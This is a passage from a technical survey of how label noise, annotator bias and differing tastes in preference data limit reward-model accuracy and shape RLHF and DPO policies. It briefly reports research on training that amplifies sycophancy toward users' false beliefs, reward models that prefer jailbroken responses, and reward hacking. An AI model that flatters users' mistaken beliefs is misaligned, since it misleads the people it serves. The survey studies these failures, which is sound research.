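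Nobody knows the exact values of p for preference pairs, so in practice the ceiling is estimated as the average share of votes for the more popular response. This estimate tends to be too high. With five votes per pair, for example, the more popular response gets at least three even if everyone chose at random. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that the estimate is never too low on average. The bias shrinks in proportion to the number of votes where one response is clearly more popular, but only in proportion to the square root of that number where annotators are evenly divided.

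Predicting each annotator's vote from the majority of the other votes on the same pair, with half a point for a tie, avoids this inflation. The held-out vote does not influence the prediction, so random choices score 50% on average. This estimate tends to be too low because a handful of votes sometimes favours the wrong response. With three votes per pair, it equals the observed agreement.

The table shows what each method gives on average when every pair is evenly split and when every pair splits 80/20.

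| Votes per pair | Larger vote share, even pairs | Held-out vote, even pairs | Larger vote share, 80/20 pairs | Held-out vote, 80/20 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 68.0% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 50.0% | 81.4% | 73.8% |
| 10 | 62.3% | 50.0% | 80.1% | 78.8% |
| 50 | 55.6% | 50.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| True ceiling | 50.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

On average, the true ceiling lies between the two estimates, so it makes sense to report both. Ishida and colleagues also describe an unbiased version for cases where researchers already know which label is more popular on each item. This version needs only one fresh vote per item and estimates the ceiling as the share of those votes that match the more popular label. The held-out method approximates this by using the other votes to guess the more popular label.

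Some image datasets have enough labels per image that the bias hardly matters. CIFAR-10H has about 50, and Ushio and colleagues calculate that the bias in a two-class version is below 0.3 percentage points. Preference datasets with repeated votes usually have only three to five votes per pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few preference datasets keep each annotator's labels. In PRISM, each participant had their own conversation, so no two people rated the same item.

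*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how much the estimated ceiling depends on the method when each item has only a few labels. The study used comments labelled by emotion, with an average of 3.4 annotators per comment. With seven emotion categories, the estimated ceiling was 74% using simple vote shares and 61% using a correction for small samples. A standard classifier scored 61%, so it was either 13 points below the ceiling or at it, depending on the method. Inoshita concludes only that at least a third of the classifier's errors are unavoidable. Inoshita also used separate annotators to estimate the ceiling and to score the classifier, because otherwise the same chance variation would affect both.

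### The TASTE ceilings

For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare images from four text-to-image models on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, and collected five votes per pair. Each criterion had 80 prompts, and the four images for each prompt make six pairs, for a total of 4,320 pairs. The calculations would be the same for a language model's text responses.

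The paper gives two ceilings. The first, 0.741, is the larger vote count divided by five, averaged over pairs. Zhu and colleagues describe it as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but the majority in their formula includes that designer's own vote. The second, 0.767, is the accuracy of an "oracle" that is always right when the designers split 5–0 or 4–1 and right half the time when they split 3–2. The table compares both ceilings with the accuracy of a designer whose own vote is excluded from the majority.

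| Split | Share of TASTE pairs | Share if votes were coin flips | Larger count ÷ 5 | Oracle | Held-out designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 6.25% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 31.25% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 62.5% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average, TASTE | | | 0.741 | 0.767 | 0.602 |
| Average, coin flips | | | 0.6875 | 0.6875 | 0.5 |

A 3–2 split scores 0.3 when each vote is removed in turn and compared with the other four. Removing one of the three majority votes leaves a 2–2 tie, which scores 0.5, and removing one of the two minority votes leaves a 3–1 majority against it, which scores 0. The average over the five votes is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 0.3.

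If the designers chose at random, no model could do better than 0.5, yet both published ceilings would be 0.6875. One of the paper's tables gives 0.625 as the random value for the first ceiling, but the vote distribution in its appendix gives 0.6875. So 0.741 is only about 5 points above the value that random choices would produce. The oracle has the same problem, because it assumes that a model could predict every 4–1 split, including those that arose by chance.

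Agreement gives a better upper limit. Two designers agree on every 5–0 pair, 60% of 4–1 pairs and 40% of 3–2 pairs, so G is 0.576. By the formula, the accuracy ceiling for predicting a fresh designer's vote is at most 0.695. The held-out score implies that the ceiling is at least 0.60, ignoring sampling error. Both published figures are above this range.

Zhu and colleagues score models against the majority vote of all five designers, which is easier to predict than a single vote. The accuracy ceiling for that target is between about 0.60 and 0.83. The upper end assumes that every pair has the same underlying split. Their best model scores 0.611. They estimate that it has captured roughly half of the available signal, but the data are consistent with anything from a third to nearly all of it. They also advise treating any accuracy above 0.78 as a sign of leakage or mismatched labels, although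 a very good model might reach that level without either problem.

The results by level of agreement show more clearly that the model has room to improve. It gets only 65.3% of the unanimous pairs right, and label noise can't explain most of those errors. Some of these pairs are probably unanimous by chance, but if all five designers had chosen at random, only about 6% of all pairs would have been unanimous, compared with the 17.3% observed. On pairs split 3–2, the model scores 60.2%, against a reported human level of 60%. The human figure is 60% by definition, because three of the five designers are always in the majority on these pairs.

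### Soft labels from other sources

A soft label is a number between 0 and 1 representing the preference probability. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use vote shares as soft labels to train reward models. When a dataset has only one vote per pair, researchers could instead use annotators' stated confidence or a model's output probabilities. These numbers may be systematically distorted, and unlike the noise in vote shares, the distortion doesn't shrink as more people vote.

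An estimated accuracy ceiling can be wrong, as it was for CIFAR-10H. Ushio and colleagues found that the dataset's soft labels implied a Bayes error higher than the 0.05% test error of an existing image classifier. A model that appears to beat its ceiling may have seen the test labels, but here the ceiling was set too low. The annotators saw shrunken images, some of which were harder to recognise as a result, while the original labels effectively came from the full-size versions.

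Ushio and colleagues show that calibrating a reward model, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, is not enough to recover the true ceiling from its probabilities. If everyone agrees on every pair, preferring the first response in a random half of the pairs and the second in the rest, the true ceiling is 100%. Yet a model that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on these pairs and implies a ceiling of 50%. More generally, a calibrated reward model's average confidence in its preferred response equals its accuracy, so the probabilities of a model with 70% accuracy imply a ceiling of 70%, however much it has failed to learn.

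Ushio and colleagues prove that isotonic calibration gives an estimate of the Bayes error that converges to the true value as the number of items grows, if the soft labels at least rank the items correctly by true probability. The method requires one real vote per item. It sorts the items by soft label and finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the votes. This could be useful if annotators' confidence reliably orders pairs by how divided people are. It is less useful with a reward model's own probabilities, because a reward model that ordered every pair correctly, in both directions, would always pick the majority's response and would already be at the ceiling.

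### How noisy test labels hide skill

When labels contain random mistakes, a model's measured accuracy understates how often it is right. Suppose each test pair has a true label, and a flip rate of e reverses labels at random. A model that matches a share t of the true labels will match this share of the recorded ones:

$$t(1-e) + (1-t)e \;=\; e + (1-2e)\,t$$

If a model matches 90% of the true labels and a quarter of the recorded labels are flipped, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%. A perfect model would score 75%, and an 80% model would score 65%. Flipping a quarter of the labels halves the difference in measured accuracy between any two models. If each model were tested on a separate random sample, detecting the difference between the 90% and 80% models would take about seven times as many pairs as with clean labels.

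Researchers can reverse the formula to recover t if they know e, but measuring e requires true labels, which they normally don't have. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) addresses this by relating annotators' unobserved accuracy to their observed agreement with each other. If every label is equally likely to be wrong and mistakes are independent, two annotators agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². A flip rate of 25% would produce 62.5% agreement, close to Anthropic's figure, although some of its annotators' disagreement was surely a difference of opinion.

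The correction fails if the mistakes aren't random. A model can raise its measured accuracy by learning a bias that annotators share. If mistakes are concentrated on pairs that the model is also more likely to get wrong, using a single flip rate gives the wrong estimate. The correction also has no clear meaning when people disagree because their tastes differ, since there is no true label to recover.

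Noise in training labels affects measured accuracy differently from noise in test labels, because a reward model can average it out over many similar pairs. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and found that reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak test accuracy. These percentages somewhat overstate the models' robustness, because random guessing, which is 50% accurate, would keep 71% of a 70% peak. Flipping 30% of the test labels would lower a model's measured accuracy from 90% to 66%, and averaging can't restore the lost points.

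Random noise in test labels usually affects the ranking of models less than their measured accuracy, because it shrinks every difference in accuracy by the same factor. *Whose Gold?* reports that two pools of annotators reached opposite majority verdicts on 29.8% of items but produced the same ranking of six models. That result depended on the small number of models, because the same disturbance would change a ranking of ten with probability 0.86. An accuracy ceiling is also specific to one pool of annotators, because a model that perfectly predicted one pool's majority verdicts would match the other's only about 70% of the time.

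### Reward models compared with their ceilings

Few studies report both a reward model's accuracy and enough repeated votes on the same kind of data to estimate the ceiling, the highest accuracy a model could reach. The table includes two such studies from 2026 and uses InstructGPT as an older reference point. Each ceiling is a range calculated from agreement between annotators. For TASTE, the lower limit of the range is the held-out score.

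| Data | What the model predicts | Model accuracy | Possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT comparisons (2022) | One annotator's label | 72.4% | 73–84% |
| Research reports (Lv and colleagues) | Majority of at least three experts | 65.7% | 71–92% |
| TASTE | Majority of five designers | 61.1% | 60–83% |

The upper limit for the research reports assumes three votes per pair, and would be higher with more. The InstructGPT model could be more than 10 points below its limit if most pairs had similar splits, even though its accuracy is almost level with human agreement. To narrow these ranges, researchers would have to collect more votes on each pair, even if that meant testing on fewer pairs.

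*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* makes a similar comparison for language models that act as judges. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best judge scored 0.316 against five annotators, and each annotator scored between 0.299 and 0.407 against the other four. The paper concludes that the annotators' disagreement "sets the ceiling on this task". However, the scores compare individual votes with each other, so they are another measure of agreement. The best judge predicts the annotators' votes about as well as a typical annotator does, but a judge that reliably found the most common verdict could do better than either.

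Most papers that report a reward model's accuracy don't estimate the highest accuracy possible. Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with several votes per pair, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3. With a three-billion-parameter base model, the reward models scored about 56% to 63% on PPE, a separate benchmark of human preferences, and much higher on RewardBench, where the better response is usually clear. Fang and colleagues don't estimate the highest possible accuracy on either benchmark, so the low PPE scores could be due to weak models, disagreement among annotators, or both.

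Comparing two reward models on the same human judgments can reveal that the weaker one is below the ceiling, even without repeated votes. *DualEval* (2026) compared a proprietary and a public reward model this way, excluding ties. The proprietary model predicted 74.2% of the winners on 376 general prompts and 87.5% on 120 mathematics prompts, while the public model predicted 59.6% and 70.8%. No model can exceed the ceiling except by luck or leakage, so the public model's errors can't all be due to label noise. The proprietary model may also be below the ceiling, but these results can't show by how much.

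## Which kinds of noise more data can overcome

Disagreement limits the share of labels a reward model can predict correctly, but it doesn't always stop the model from learning the right reward. As labels accumulate, chance variation averages out, and the fitted reward comes to depend only on the preference probabilities behind the labels. If those probabilities imply the right reward, noise only increases the number of labels needed to learn it. Otherwise, adding labels brings the model closer to a wrong reward.

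### Random flips shrink reward gaps

Suppose annotators prefer the first response in a pair with probability p, and a flip rate of e then reverses labels at random. The first response wins a label either when an annotator prefers it and the label survives, or when an annotator prefers the other response and the label flips. The preference probability in the recorded labels is therefore

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

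Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). Label flips therefore shrink every pair's distance from 50/50 by the same factor, 1 − 2e. This factor is positive whenever the flip rate e is below one half, so the majority preference stays the same.

Label noise shrinks some reward gaps by a larger factor than others because the Bradley-Terry formula is nonlinear. The table shows the gaps a reward model learns from unlimited labels at a flip rate of 0.2.

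| True reward gap | True split | Recorded split | Inferred gap | Share of gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62/38 | 57/43 | 0.30 | 59% |
| 1 | 73/27 | 64/36 | 0.57 | 57% |
| 3 | 95/5 | 77/23 | 1.22 | 41% |
| 5 | 99/1 | 80/20 | 1.36 | 27% |

Even an infinite gap would look like 1.39, since a fifth of the labels would still go the wrong way.

The best policy depends on reward divided by beta, so developers could restore either gap by lowering beta, but no single beta restores both. Dividing beta by 1.76 restores the gap of 1 but makes the gap of 3 act like 2.14. Dividing it by 2.46 restores the gap of 3 but inflates the gap of 1 to 1.40.

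The shrinkage does most harm when the reference policy rarely produces the better response. Suppose it produces the better of two responses a thousandth as often as the worse one, the true gap is 1 and beta is 0.1. The trained policy would choose the better response 96% of the time with clean labels, but only 23% of the time if 20% of the labels were flipped.

Developers who know the flip rate e can recover the true preference probability p from the observed probability p′ by calculating p = (p′ − e)/(1 − 2e). *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* derives the equivalent correction for reward gaps and shows that flips distort DPO's implicit rewards in the same way. Without an estimate of e, collecting more labels does not correct the shrinkage in reward gaps. A 77/23 split could come from a reward gap of 3 with 20% flips or from a gap of 1.22 with none, and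 no number of extra votes on that pair will distinguish the two.

Keeping the majority right on every pair is also not quite enough to keep the whole ranking right. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to unlimited comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. At the best fit, the wins that the model predicts for each response must equal the response's actual wins:

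$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a \text{ beats } b)$$

The left side increases with the reward of a, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward. The proof assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often, but it also works if the two responses in each pair are sampled independently from one model. Random flips at rate e turn a Borda count of B into (1 − 2e)B + e, which preserves the order for any e below one half, so the full ranking by reward stays the same under either condition.

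Randomly flipped labels may change the ranking of responses if developers choose pairs unevenly. Suppose annotators compare response A only with C, B only with D, and D with C. A's true reward is 3 above C's, B's is 1.4 above D's, and D's is 1.4 above C's. A should therefore rank above B, which is only 2.8 above C. But if each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, the estimated gap shrinks to 1.22 between A and C and to 0.76 for each of the other two pairs. This puts B 1.52 above C and ranks it ahead of A, and collecting more labels for the same pairs doesn't correct the order.

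### What flips cost in labels

The share of n labels that favour the first response has a standard error of √(p′(1 − p′)/n), or about 1/(2√n) unless the pair is lopsided. Flips barely change this error on a fairly even pair, but they multiply the distance from 50/50 by 1 − 2e. To keep that distance equally many standard errors wide, the number of labels must grow by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

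Flipped labels multiply the number of labels needed by about 2.8 at a flip rate of 0.2 and by 25 at a flip rate of 0.4. For the necklace pair, which splits 60/40, about 96 clean labels put the majority two standard errors from a tie. With 20% flips it takes about 274 labels, and with 40% flips about 2,500. A reward model pools similar pairs, so developers don't need this many labels for each pair, but the multiplier still applies to the dataset as a whole.

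Estimating the size of a lopsided preference takes more labels. When clean labels favour one response 95% of the time, they vary little. Flips shrink the signal and add a lot of variation. At a flip rate of 0.2, estimating the preference probability to the same precision takes about ten times as many labels as it would with clean labels.

When people are almost evenly split between two responses, identifying the majority preference takes many labels, even if none are mistaken. With a 51/49 split, it takes about 10,000 error-free labels to put the majority two standard errors from a tie. However, ranking such a pair wrongly usually does little harm, because under the Bradley-Terry model the two responses are almost equally good.

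Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, obtain the same multiplier for a trained policy. They use a version of the DPO loss that corrects for a known flip rate, and prove that the policy's shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n the number of labels. Holding this bound fixed as e rises requires 1/(1 − 2e)² times the data. The result is an upper limit on the shortfall, so it shows that this much extra data is enough, while the calculation for a single pair shows why less wouldn't do.

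The theorem covers policies whose log-probabilities depend linearly on a fixed set of features, and requires the reference policy's responses to vary along all of those features. For neural networks, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues give a bound on the error in the policy's parameters, but part of that bound stays above zero however much data there is. That part remains even with clean labels, and an upper bound that stays above zero doesn't prove that the error does, so the result isn't evidence that noise sets a lasting limit.

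### Mistakes that depend on the pair

People probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Pan and colleagues argue that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more errors, and they criticise earlier correction methods for assuming a uniform error rate. If each pair has its own flip rate below one half, the majority preference in every pair stays the same, but some majorities shrink far more than others. This can change the ranking even when annotators compare every pair equally often.

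Suppose the true rewards are 2 for a technical answer, 1 for a simple answer and 0 for a poor answer. Annotators find the technical answer hard to judge, so comparisons involving it have a flip rate of 0.4, while the comparison between the simple and poor answers has a flip rate of 0.1.

| Comparison | True split | Recorded split |
|---|---|---|
| Technical against simple | 73/27 | 55/45 |
| Technical against poor | 88/12 | 58/42 |
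| Simple against poor | 73/27 | 68/32 |

The technical answer wins both of its comparisons, but it averages 56.1% of the votes while the simple answer averages 56.9%. By the Borda result, the reward model therefore ranks the simple answer first, with a learned gap of only about 0.02. With beta at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the policy would produce the simple answer slightly more often than the technical one. If the labels were clean, it would produce the technical answer 22,000 times as often as the simple one.

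Errors of this kind pull the scores of hard-to-judge responses towards the middle, so good responses score too low and bad ones too high. More votes can't fix this, because a 55/45 split looks the same whether the two responses are nearly equal or one is clearly better and annotators often miss it. The problem is worse if most annotators make the same mistake on a pair, such as missing an error in a persuasive proof, because more labels then strengthen a majority that is wrong.

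Pan and colleagues derive what they call an "irreducible noise barrier", equal to the average error rate times the largest possible loss. The name is too strong, because the barrier is a term in an upper limit on the reward model's error and doesn't prove that any model must make that much error. The same term appears when the flip rate is uniform, even though unlimited labels would then still reveal the right majority on every pair.

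### Biases that annotators share

Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by a reward gap of 0.3, measured by some standard other than the labels, but annotators' preference for length adds 0.5 to the long answer. They then choose as if the long answer were better by 0.2, and 55% of them pick it. In general, if annotators choose according to r + b, where r is the true reward and b is the bias, the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model with reward r + b. As the number of labels grows, the reward model converges on r + b, and r cannot be separated from b using the labels alone.

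In this example, collecting more labels does harm because it makes the majority less likely to pick the short answer. A majority of 11 annotators would pick it by chance 37% of the time, compared with 16% for a majority of 101 and less than 0.1% for a majority of 1,001.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses a bias towards agreeing with the user. It assumes that the exact preference probability of every pair is known, so a shortage of labels can't explain its results. It considers pairs of responses to prompts that imply a false belief, where one response endorses the belief and the other corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing response is positive. Strong preferences count for more than slight ones in this average, so if 55% of annotators favour agreement on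 nine pairs out of ten but only 5% do on the tenth, the learned reward still favours correction on average.

Training then amplifies any bias in the reward. The paper proves that the policy becomes more agreeable when agreement correlates positively with exp(reward/beta) among the reference policy's responses. For example, if every agreeing response has a reward 0.2 higher than every correcting one, and beta is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.4. A model that agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time would do so 65% of the time after training. Training has almost no effect if the reference policy already corrects the belief nearly every time, because there are few agreeing responses to promote.

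To see how common the tilt is, the researchers took a set of factual questions that implied a mistaken answer and sampled 64 responses agreeing with the mistake and 64 correcting it for each question. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest reward, taking more samples increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This supports the account of amplification, but it doesn't show that annotator bias caused the tilt, because a reward model that can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones could also favour the wrong one.

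The paper suggests that annotators might reward agreement because a supportive response feels better or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022. The researchers offer this as a conjecture they did not test. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies similar reasoning to temporary shifts in annotators' state, which a reward model could also learn and training could then amplify. In both cases, the remedy is a different kind of evidence, such as a check on whether the answer is true.

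### One reward for people who differ

When annotators have different tastes, no single reward is true for all of them, so judging the learned reward requires a standard for combining their preferences. Researchers often use average utility, which is how much people value a response on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues count annotators' identities as "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Their Borda-count theorem covers this case and implies that the reward model ranks responses by their share of the votes, regardless of how much each annotator cares.

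Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers utility by 0.1 for 80% of users and raises it by 1 for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 0.12, but 80% of the votes go against mentioning the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

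Randomness in each person's choices doesn't solve the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider a population in which 70% of people slightly prefer one option, by a reward gap of 1, and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the minority's gap is 4, the first option gets 51.7% of the votes, although its average reward is 0.5 lower. If the minority's gap is 40, the first option's average reward is 11.3 lower, but it still gets 51.2% of the votes, because people who already choose an option 98% of the time can hardly vote for it more often. They also show that, for normally distributed data, fitting a single reward gives less weight to people whose choices are more predictable.

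Giving less weight to strong feelings is not always bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the learned ranking matches average utility if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. But that condition seems unlikely to hold for a topic like the Pell Grant, where opinions vary far more than they would about the wording of a greeting.

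Their experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which annotators judged some pairs of responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. To test the effect of combining the two standards, the researchers trained reward models on each part separately and on both together. They then tested the models on pairs containing a safe response and a response to a successful jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training).

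| Training labels | Preferred the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is worse than the helpfulness model at judging helpfulness and worse than the harmlessness model at rejecting jailbreaks. More labels in the same proportions would probably improve it somewhat, but the labels still wouldn't indicate which standard each annotator had used.

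Differing preferences can also produce majority cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), which no single reward can fit. If everyone chooses according to the same Bradley-Terry reward, cycles disappear as the pool of annotators grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that cycles instead become almost certain as the pool grows, which therefore can't be true of every population. How often real annotators produce cycles is an empirical question.

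### How much average utility a method can lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no procedure can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility can be lost as a result. In their model, each person assigns each response a value between 0 and 1, and prefers one response to another with probability σ(k × the difference in value), where k measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. (The paper calls this number β, but it is unrelated to the weight on staying close to the reference policy.) A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means that the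 method's policy always matches the best permitted one.

If each person judges one pair and there are many responses to choose from, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

(e is the base of natural logarithms). If people choose their favourite response over their least favourite 99% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. In the worst case, the policy would deliver only 43% of the average utility it could have.

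*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that a population's votes can fail to reveal the best response at any sample size, even if the method chooses which pairs people judge. For example, suppose 19% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The first group chooses A 99% of the time and the second group chooses it 39% of the time, so A gets half the votes against every alternative. The other responses tie with each other because each person values them equally. Every comparison is therefore 50/50, although A has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08.

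The limit depends on each person judging only one pair. If people in this example judged several pairs each, developers could see that some of them almost always choose A, and infer that they care about it. But standard reward modelling ignores such patterns, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the limit applies to RLHF however many pairs each person judges.

RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, may do worse than the limit. If the policy can move any distance from the reference policy, their distortion at k = 4.6 is above 2.34 and at most 5.5. If the policy must stay close, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. This happens when most comparisons involve a response that the reference policy almost never produces. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but can misjudge the responses the policy has to choose between.

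Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to that mismatch. For RLHF with rewards clipped to a limited range, they find that distortion grows roughly in proportion to k times the size of the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the preference pairs come from the reference policy, RLHF is within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and the later one is considerably more favourable to RLHF. Developers can avoid the mismatch by collecting labels on their own model's responses, but many public datasets contain responses from other models.

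### What happens to a 60/40 split

Differing preferences also create a problem that has nothing to do with strength of feeling. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that when there are two possible responses, the best policy under both RLHF and DPO gives each one a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\;p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

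where p(y) is the response's share of the votes. This is why, with equal starting odds and beta at 0.1, the 60/40 split on the necklace pair becomes 98/2 in the policy. An 80/20 split would become 99.9999%. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually set beta between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises vote shares to a power between 10 and 100.

More labels make the majority's answer more likely to win. If 60% of people prefer the long answer, a sample of 100 labels could easily split anywhere from 55/45 to 65/35, and the policy would then give the long answer between 88% and 99.8% of the time. An unlucky sample of 48/52 would reduce that to 31%. Even with unlimited labels, the policy gives the long answer 98% of the time, so the 40% of people who prefer the short answer almost never get it. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels makes the policy less lopsided, since the recorded split becomes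 56/44 and the policy's becomes 92/8.

Whether the 98/2 policy is a failure depends on why annotators disagreed. If each annotator found it hard to choose between the answers, the minority loses little. If some votes were mistakes, favouring the majority can even help, as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge, because it works like a majority vote. If the split reflects lasting differences in taste, the 98/2 policy gives a randomly chosen person their preferred answer about 60% of the time. A policy that reproduced the 60/40 split would do so only 52% of the time, although it would serve the minority more often. No policy that treats everyone alike can exceed 60% on this pair, however many labels it is trained on, but one given each person's taste could reach 100%.

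Brodkey and colleagues tested how much it helps to know which groups people belong to. They used people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured the results on held-out ratings. A method that gave everyone the same mix of coffees had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. Their method, which adjusts the mix to people's groups, reduced this to 1.08. Both figures are far below the theoretical worst case of 2.34 at k = 4.6, though choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the possible responses to a prompt.

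Close calls and random flips therefore mainly increase the number of labels needed, while mistakes that depend on the pair, shared biases and differing tastes can limit what the model learns however many labels are collected. The table shows the effect each kind of noise would have with unlimited labels and what else would help.

| Kind of noise | Result with unlimited labels | What would remove the remaining error |
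|---|---|---|
| Close calls | Correct reward gaps, if the Bradley-Terry model holds | No error remains |
| Random flips | Correct majorities, but reward gaps that are too small | An estimate of the flip rate |
| Mistakes that depend on the pair | Possibly the wrong ranking, even if every majority is correct | Independent checks on the pairs people find hard |
| Shared biases | A reward that includes the bias | A standard of quality other than the labels |
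| Differing tastes | A ranking by share of votes, and one policy for everyone | Several labels from each person, and information about users |

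## What noise does to RLHF with a reward model

In RLHF, label noise affects the policy only through the reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, so the reward model's worst mistakes affect the policy far more than they affect the model's average accuracy. A reward model trained on noisy labels can therefore keep most of its accuracy and still be a worse guide for the policy.

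### Training the reward model on flipped labels

Shen and colleagues trained reward models from four base models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, flipping an increasing share of the training labels. They write that performance "remains unaffected" until 30 to 40% of labels are flipped, but their figures are less reassuring. At 30%, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 88% of their peak accuracy, but Llama2-7B kept only 79% on HH-RLHF. If its peak accuracy was 70%, that is a fall to about 55%, which leaves a quarter of its original advantage over guessing.

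The reward models' confidence fell more consistently than their accuracy. As the flip rate rose, the probabilities they gave to the better response clustered around 0.5 for every dataset and model size. On one dataset, the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) dropped from 0.183 to 0.086 at 30% flips. The original model was overconfident, so anything that lowered its confidence would have reduced this error.

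A reward model can stay accurate while its reward gaps shrink, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Suppose a pair has a true gap of 1, and the reward model learns enough from similar pairs to have the equivalent of 100 labels for this one.

| Flip rate | Expected split in the labels | Gap implied by that split | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73/27 | 1.00 | Over 99.9% |
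| 20% | 64/36 | 0.57 | 99.8% |
| 30% | 59/41 | 0.37 | 97% |
| 40% | 55/45 | 0.19 | 82% |
| 45% | 52/48 | 0.09 | 68% |

At a flip rate of 30%, almost two thirds of the gap has gone, but the expected split is still nearly two standard errors from a tie. As the flip rate rises from 30% to 40%, the chance of a correct ranking drops by 15 percentage points. Four times as many labels would bring that chance back to 97% at the 40% flip rate, so the flip rate at which accuracy collapses depends on the size of the dataset. It is lower for pairs with smaller gaps.

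Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with graded labels in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2 comparisons, which are labelled from −3 to +3, and replaced some labels with one of the seven levels drawn at random. Three levels favour each response and one is a tie, so a replacement reverses the original preference three times in seven and keeps its direction just as often. These cases cancel out, so replacing 50% of labels weakens the average preference about as much as flipping 25%.

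| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench average | RewardBench, easier chat | RewardBench, hard chat | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 45.2% |

(RM-Bench is a second benchmark for reward models, with pairs designed to expose a preference for length and formatting.)

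With half the labels replaced, the reward model lost 11% of its advantage over guessing on the easier chat pairs and 40% on the hard ones. This fits the calculation above if the hard pairs have small gaps. An average over mostly easy pairs would hide much of the loss on the hard ones.

The drop from 84.3% to 80.4% is harder to interpret, because scores varied nearly as much in a separate test that reversed no preferences. In that test, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels up or down by one level. The RewardBench average ranged from 80.8% to 84.6% with no clear trend, and was highest when every label was shifted.

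Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, varied the amount of data as well as the noise. The table shows how well their ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models predicted held-out labels from the same source as the training data.

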